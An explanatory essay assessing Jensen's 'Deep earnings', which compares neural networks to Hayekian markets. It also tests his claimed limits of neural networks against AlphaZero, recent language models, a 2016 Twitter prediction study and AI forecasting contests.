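Jensen knows about the objective function and looks for its counterpart in the market. He pairs it with Hayek's claim that prices induce people to act for the benefit of the whole system, then asks whether they do. He also notes that real markets have designers. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth €100 to someone and the best rival bid is €80, a bid of €100 wins it for €80, and bidding €120 brings no further gain. If the rival bids €110, a bid of €120 wins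 the painting at a loss of €10. Honest bidding is the best strategy, so the rule leads bidders to reveal what the item is worth to them. Other auctions are designed to finish within a fixed time or to keep buyers' interest secret. These examples make markets look more like neural networks, but the more a market is designed, the less it resembles the spontaneous order that Hayek was defending.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025), an independent paper by two computer scientists, allows a stricter test of the comparison. According to the paper, market-based AI was a promising separate line of research before neural networks prevailed. In the simplest market it describes, programs bid for the right to act. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts, collects any reward and then sells the right to the next bidder. Training consists of the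 resulting changes in wealth, as programs that act usefully grow rich and those that overbid lose money and with it their influence.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that for any fully connected network of a standard type there is a market that performs the same calculation. This falls short of vindicating Jensen, because the proof gives money only to traders who already hold the finished network's weights. It shows that a market can imitate a trained network, but not that trading would have found the weights. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also say that the usual training method, backpropagation, is not a special case of their market.

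They do find a resemblance between backpropagation and prices. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, multiplying at each step by how strongly one unit affects the next. Prices can travel back along a supply chain by the same rule:

value of one more unit of input = extra output it yields × price of the output

Suppose bread sells for €4 a kilo, and each kilo of flour yields 1.5 kilos of bread. Leaving other costs aside, a baker can offer up to 1.5 × 4 = €6 for a kilo of flour. If each kilo of wheat yields 0.8 kilos of flour, the miller can offer up to 0.8 × 6 = €4.80 for a kilo of wheat. The price offered to the farmer then reflects how much consumers value bread, without the farmer or the consumers needing to know about each other. This rule of multiplying the output price by the yield works only if output prices are stable enough to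 estimate and the chain of traders stays fixed.

This is the closest mathematical match between markets and neural networks. Jensen was right to suspect a formal similarity, but he probably matched the wrong parts. He compares prices with weights, whereas here prices correspond to the correction signals that pass backwards during training, and weights correspond to the recipes traders use to turn inputs into outputs.

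Jensen himself concedes other differences. A network's inputs, such as photographs, come from outside it, whereas a market's inputs include the desires of the people in it. He thinks this matters for economic warfare and for environmental damage that falls on people outside a transaction. A network also learns first and predicts afterwards, whereas prices never stop changing. Hayek would have insisted on this, since he saw competition as a voyage into the unknown and disliked the word "equilibrium" because it implies that people have already discovered all the facts.

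The remaining concession is that Hayek's doctrine of ignorance can't be used to prove that markets beat every alternative. Economists can show that a market uses private information efficiently only if they write that information into their model, and Jensen observes that if anyone could do so in reality, the market would no longer be needed. This is also a difference between markets and networks, because a developer can test a network on new pictures whose correct labels are known, but there are no known correct answers for testing an economy.

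The comparison between neural networks and Hayek's markets holds only in a general sense. In both, many small local adjustments produce a usable summary of more detail than anyone could write down, which helps explain why both can outperform explicit rules. But the same is true of evolution by natural selection, so the likeness is too broad to show that neural networks contain neoliberalism in particular.

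### Who has answered *Deep earnings*?

Jensen's *Deep earnings* appears to have had no full review by an economist, a sociologist or an AI researcher, although a newspaper or specialist journal may have published a notice. IDEAS, a bibliographic database for economics, lists no work that cites the book. IDEAS would easily miss citations by philosophers or historians of computing, so the lack of listed citations is better evidence about economists' interest than about anyone else's.

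Jensen's talk to France's AI association and his chapter in *Penser l'intelligence artificielle* gave others a chance to respond, but these invitations show interest in the subject, not agreement with his thesis. Independent work on the subject continues. *The Ideology of the Neural Network* (2026) presents the neural network as a figure that helped carry ideas from human biology into the organisation of technical and economic systems. But Jensen himself raised most of the published objections to his comparison. No economist seems to have challenged his account of prices in print, and no AI researcher seems to have challenged his account of weights.

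## Have the limits that Jensen set for neural networks held?

In *Deep earnings*, Jensen judges a predictive tool by how well it fits its object. He distinguishes three settings by how much things vary in them. Equations are very powerful in a laboratory, where scientists have made a small part of the world reproducible. Neural networks do better than equations in a framed world, because they can handle some irregularity. In daily life, things vary too much for either, and human intuition is the better tool.

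Jensen uses the digit zero as an example. Older, rule-based AI programs could recognise a computer-printed zero because its shape never varied. From the 1980s, neural networks could also read handwritten zeros. But Jensen writes that if someone describes zero as the digit that looks like the moon, any human understands and the computer is stuck.

### AlphaZero in its frame

Jensen's main example of a framed world is chess, and his main example of a network is DeepMind's AlphaZero. Earlier chess programs, such as IBM's Deep Blue, searched many moves ahead and scored each position with a formula that people had written. The formula began with the values of the pieces (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop) and added terms for things like the king's safety.

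AlphaZero starts from the rules alone. For any position, its network estimates the probability of winning and of playing each move. The weights are random at first, so the estimates are useless. The program plays a few hundred thousand games against itself, almost at random, and adjusts the weights to favour the positions and moves that led to wins. It then repeats the cycle with the improved network.

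AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then the best chess program. In one game it left a pawn it could have taken, and Stockfish's bishop was stuck behind Stockfish's own pawns for the rest of the game. The former world champion Garry Kasparov said that because AlphaZero had programmed itself, its style "reflects the truth" of chess. Jensen proposes a good test of Kasparov's claim, which is to train many AlphaZeros with different architectures and see whether they all develop the same style.

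In his CNRS slides for the French AI association, Jensen listed several limits of neural networks. He wrote that they work only with a suitable architecture and suitable data, and that we don't know the limits of their intelligence because we don't understand it. Adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead networks, can fool them. He also wrote that networks "do not predict, only reproduce the past", and a table in the slides lists their "low generality".

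### The moon and other unfamiliar things

The moon example has held up worst, because language models handle such descriptions easily. Jensen had in mind a digit-reading network that takes only a grid of pixels as input, so it could not be given a description. A language model takes text as input and has learned from a vast amount of it, including comparisons between round things. Since a language model is also a neural network, the obstacle was the input and training data rather than the method.

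"Low generality" has not held up either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in 2026, describes one system that fills in forms, organises a calendar, builds websites and analyses scientific data. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. A digit reader could not have attempted any of this work, though the model still failed many fairly ordinary office tasks.

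OpenAI also reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar environments where it has to work out what to do. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Jensen had written that a learning program needs several million examples to match people. This is probably still true of the training as a whole, but no longer of each new task. However, the environments have fixed rules, so the result shows that a network can work out a new frame but is weaker evidence of how it would do in a world without one.

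### Only the past?

AlphaZero already fit poorly with the claim that networks only reproduce the past. It had no human games to copy, and Jensen himself writes that it found strategies professional players were only beginning to study.

Mathematics now provides a stronger counterexample. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra had already helped solve long-open mathematical problems. The training data cannot have contained the solutions, because nobody had them. If "reproduce the past" means repeating what people have already worked out, the claim is false.

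Jensen could reply that mathematics is also a framed world, though a far larger one than chess. A proof has fixed rules, and a computer can check every step of one written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. A program can therefore make any number of bad attempts and discard them. There is no comparable way to check whether a research report has picked out the important finding.

"Framed" could come to mean whatever networks turn out to do well, and then no result would count against Jensen. He would need to say in advance what makes a setting framed. A reasonable criterion would be that the rules are stable and success is easy to recognise, though Jensen himself stresses only stability.

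### Opacity and adversarial inputs

Startup-Book retells one of Jensen's examples of opacity, in which a program had to determine whether a photograph of a room showed curtains. It did best by looking for a bed, because most bedrooms have curtains. Its answers were often right, but someone who looked only at its score would not have known that it was detecting beds.

People still complain that AI models are opaque. Messéant (2026), in *Il faut une science de « l'esprit » de l'IA*, takes up a warning by Cameron Berg, the founder of Reciprocal Research, that AI models are improving faster than people's ability to understand how they work. The article is an opinion piece, so it shows that the worry persists but not how serious it is. It appeared in Contrepoints, a French magazine that favours free markets, so the complaint isn't limited to people who share Jensen's politics.

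A neural network's opacity matters less when people can check its output. Mathematicians can trust a proof without understanding the weights of the model that produced it, because they can check the proof itself. A bank that uses a network to refuse a loan can't check the refusal in the same way, so it would want to know whether the network had found the equivalent of a bed.

Jensen also mentions that other researchers could not reproduce AlphaZero, probably because the Google team had not published all its tricks, and that Facebook built an open rival. A company can end this kind of secrecy by publishing, but publishing a network's weights would not make them intelligible.

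Adversarial inputs are easier to understand with some arithmetic. Take a unit like the one that learned "or", which fires when its weighted sum reaches 1, but give it 1,000 inputs, each a shade of grey between 0 and 1. Suppose half the weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01. Someone who knows them can lighten or darken every input by just 0.1, always in the direction that raises the sum. The sum then changes by

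1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

which is the whole distance from 0 to the threshold. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. A picture can therefore look almost the same to a person while the network's answer flips. Real networks are more complicated, but they also add up many small contributions.

In his 2022 slides, Jensen quotes François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, who said in 2019 that there was no fix for this fundamental brittleness of deep networks. Chollet also devised the original ARC test, so GPT-6 Astra's result on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, is an impressive answer to doubts about novelty, but it does not address brittleness. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 chose environments that would be unfamiliar to any model, whereas an attacker searches for the input on which one particular model fails. High scores in mathematics or office work do not answer this criticism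 either, for the same reason.

### Who gets retweeted?

Jensen's main evidence on machine learning and society is a 2016 study of Twitter by Martin, Hofman and colleagues, *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. They tried to predict how often other users would retweet a message, using only what was known before its author posted it. Their data covered 852 million tweets by 51 million users in February 2015. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the first three weeks and tested it on the last week.

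They measured success with R², the share of the variation that a model explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose three tweets get 0, 2 and 10 retweets. The average is 4, and the squared distances from it are 16, 4 and 36, which add up to 56. A model that predicted 1, 3 and 8 would have squared errors of 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 6. Its R² would be 1 − 6/56, or about 0.89, which is much higher than the real results.

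| Information given to the model | R² |
|---|---|
| The message, including the past success of its link | below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | close to 0.2 |
| Facts about the user plus the user's past success | 0.42 |
| The same, for the 183 million tweets with complete information | up to 0.48 |

Jensen reports these figures broadly correctly, attributing 20% to the features of messages and users and another 20% to past success, but nearly all of the first 20% comes from the user features. He also describes the data as every English tweet of the month, but Martin and colleagues kept only tweets with links to 100 popular English-language sites.

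Jensen concludes that the model does no better than assuming tomorrow will be like today. This is nearly right, since the user's past success alone did almost as well as all the information together. But past success could predict so much only because a user's reach is fairly stable from one month to the next, which doesn't entirely fit Jensen's main objection to social equations, that people lack stable properties.

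More than half of the variation remained unexplained. Martin and colleagues suspect that much of it is chance, because elaborate models predicted barely better than one crude feature. They tested the idea on a simulated society, the kind of model Jensen distrusts, in which messages spread like an infection through a network of 7 million users. With perfect knowledge and messages of almost equal appeal, prediction could be far better than anything achieved on Twitter. Small errors in judging a message's appeal, or slightly more variety among messages, sharply lowered the limit on accuracy. This result is some of the best support for Jensen's pessimism.

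The study is also old, and its programs used a link's website and subject category but could not process the text of the linked article, whereas a language model can. Martin and colleagues accept that better features might be found. They also describe an earlier Twitter study that explained only about a third of the variation between individual messages, although its predictions were very accurate on average. A company that posts thousands of messages could use such a model for planning, even without being able to predict which ones would spread widely.

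### Catching up with the best forecasters

Forecasting contests test AI on a wider range of social events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and programs, where typical questions are who will win the elections in Nepal and whether the United States will attack Iran. In a cup from earlier in 2026, people came first and second and an AI third. Astral Codex Ten calls this a statistical dead heat, because luck plays a large part in any forecasting contest.

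Metaculus, which runs the cup, also compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.4 to 28.6, and the bots had shown no clear improvement over the previous year. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, says the professionals had won every such comparison to date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* is more favourable to the programs, concluding that the leading models have probably drawn level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's own benchmark.

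Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes such claims. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. It has not found language models equal to superforecasters in its client work, though it admits that the sample is small. Its other objections are better. Metaculus asks about the near future, which limits what anyone can conclude about longer-term forecasts. An AI that relies on market prices will also change its forecasts whenever the market moves. In one case, superforecasters ignored a swing in expectations about the US central bank, and they were right.

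Even if the bots matched the professionals, that would not show that society is predictable, because the professionals' lead measures only how much better they forecast than the bots, not how accurate either group is. Two people who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will tie on every toss, though neither can predict the result. Testing Jensen's claim about society would require comparing the bots with a naive rule, as he does with economists, and checking whether their advantage over it lasts as the questions reach further into the future.

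The programs' progress does count against another of his claims. He argued that the ordinary world should be left to human intuition because networks stop performing well when things vary too much. Elections and wars are part of the ordinary world, yet an AI came third in a forecasting contest with questions about both. Jensen may be right that such events are hard to predict, but networks may still be useful for predicting them.

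Language models also give builders of virtual societies a new tool. LLR's announcement of a talk by Étienne Ollion, *Can AI increase our knowledge of society ?* (2025), mentions researchers who use these models for surveys with synthetic data and for simulated experiments. A simulated person who answers in sentences is much more detailed than a resident of Schelling's town, which somewhat weakens Jensen's complaint about crude social atoms. His point about reflexivity holds up better, since the model learned from what people wrote in the past and real people may change their minds once they hear the forecast.

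### Jensen since 2022

Jensen's 2022 slides are less hostile to AI than his list of limits might suggest. He writes that the problem is politics, not digital technology. After comparing neural networks to markets, he asks whether AI could help with planning and coordination, since it can draw on rich data, whereas markets use only prices. He leaves the question open.

In May 2024 he presented the thesis of *Deep earnings* again at a conference (Université Paris 8, *Critique de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, 2024). Jensen spoke on the first day, and his two-sentence abstract mentions only Hayek, algorithms and markets. Generative AI, including ChatGPT, was the subject of the second day. In their introduction to the fuller programme from Université Paris 8, the organisers say that today's digital technologies neither learn nor invent. This is not Jensen's view, as his book explains step by step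 how a perceptron learns.

Jensen appears to have published nothing on language models. The most recent paper listed under his name in a computer science database dates from 2024 and concerns long-term financial trends. No machine-learning researcher appears to have commented publicly on the limits he set, so the case against them relies on independent work.
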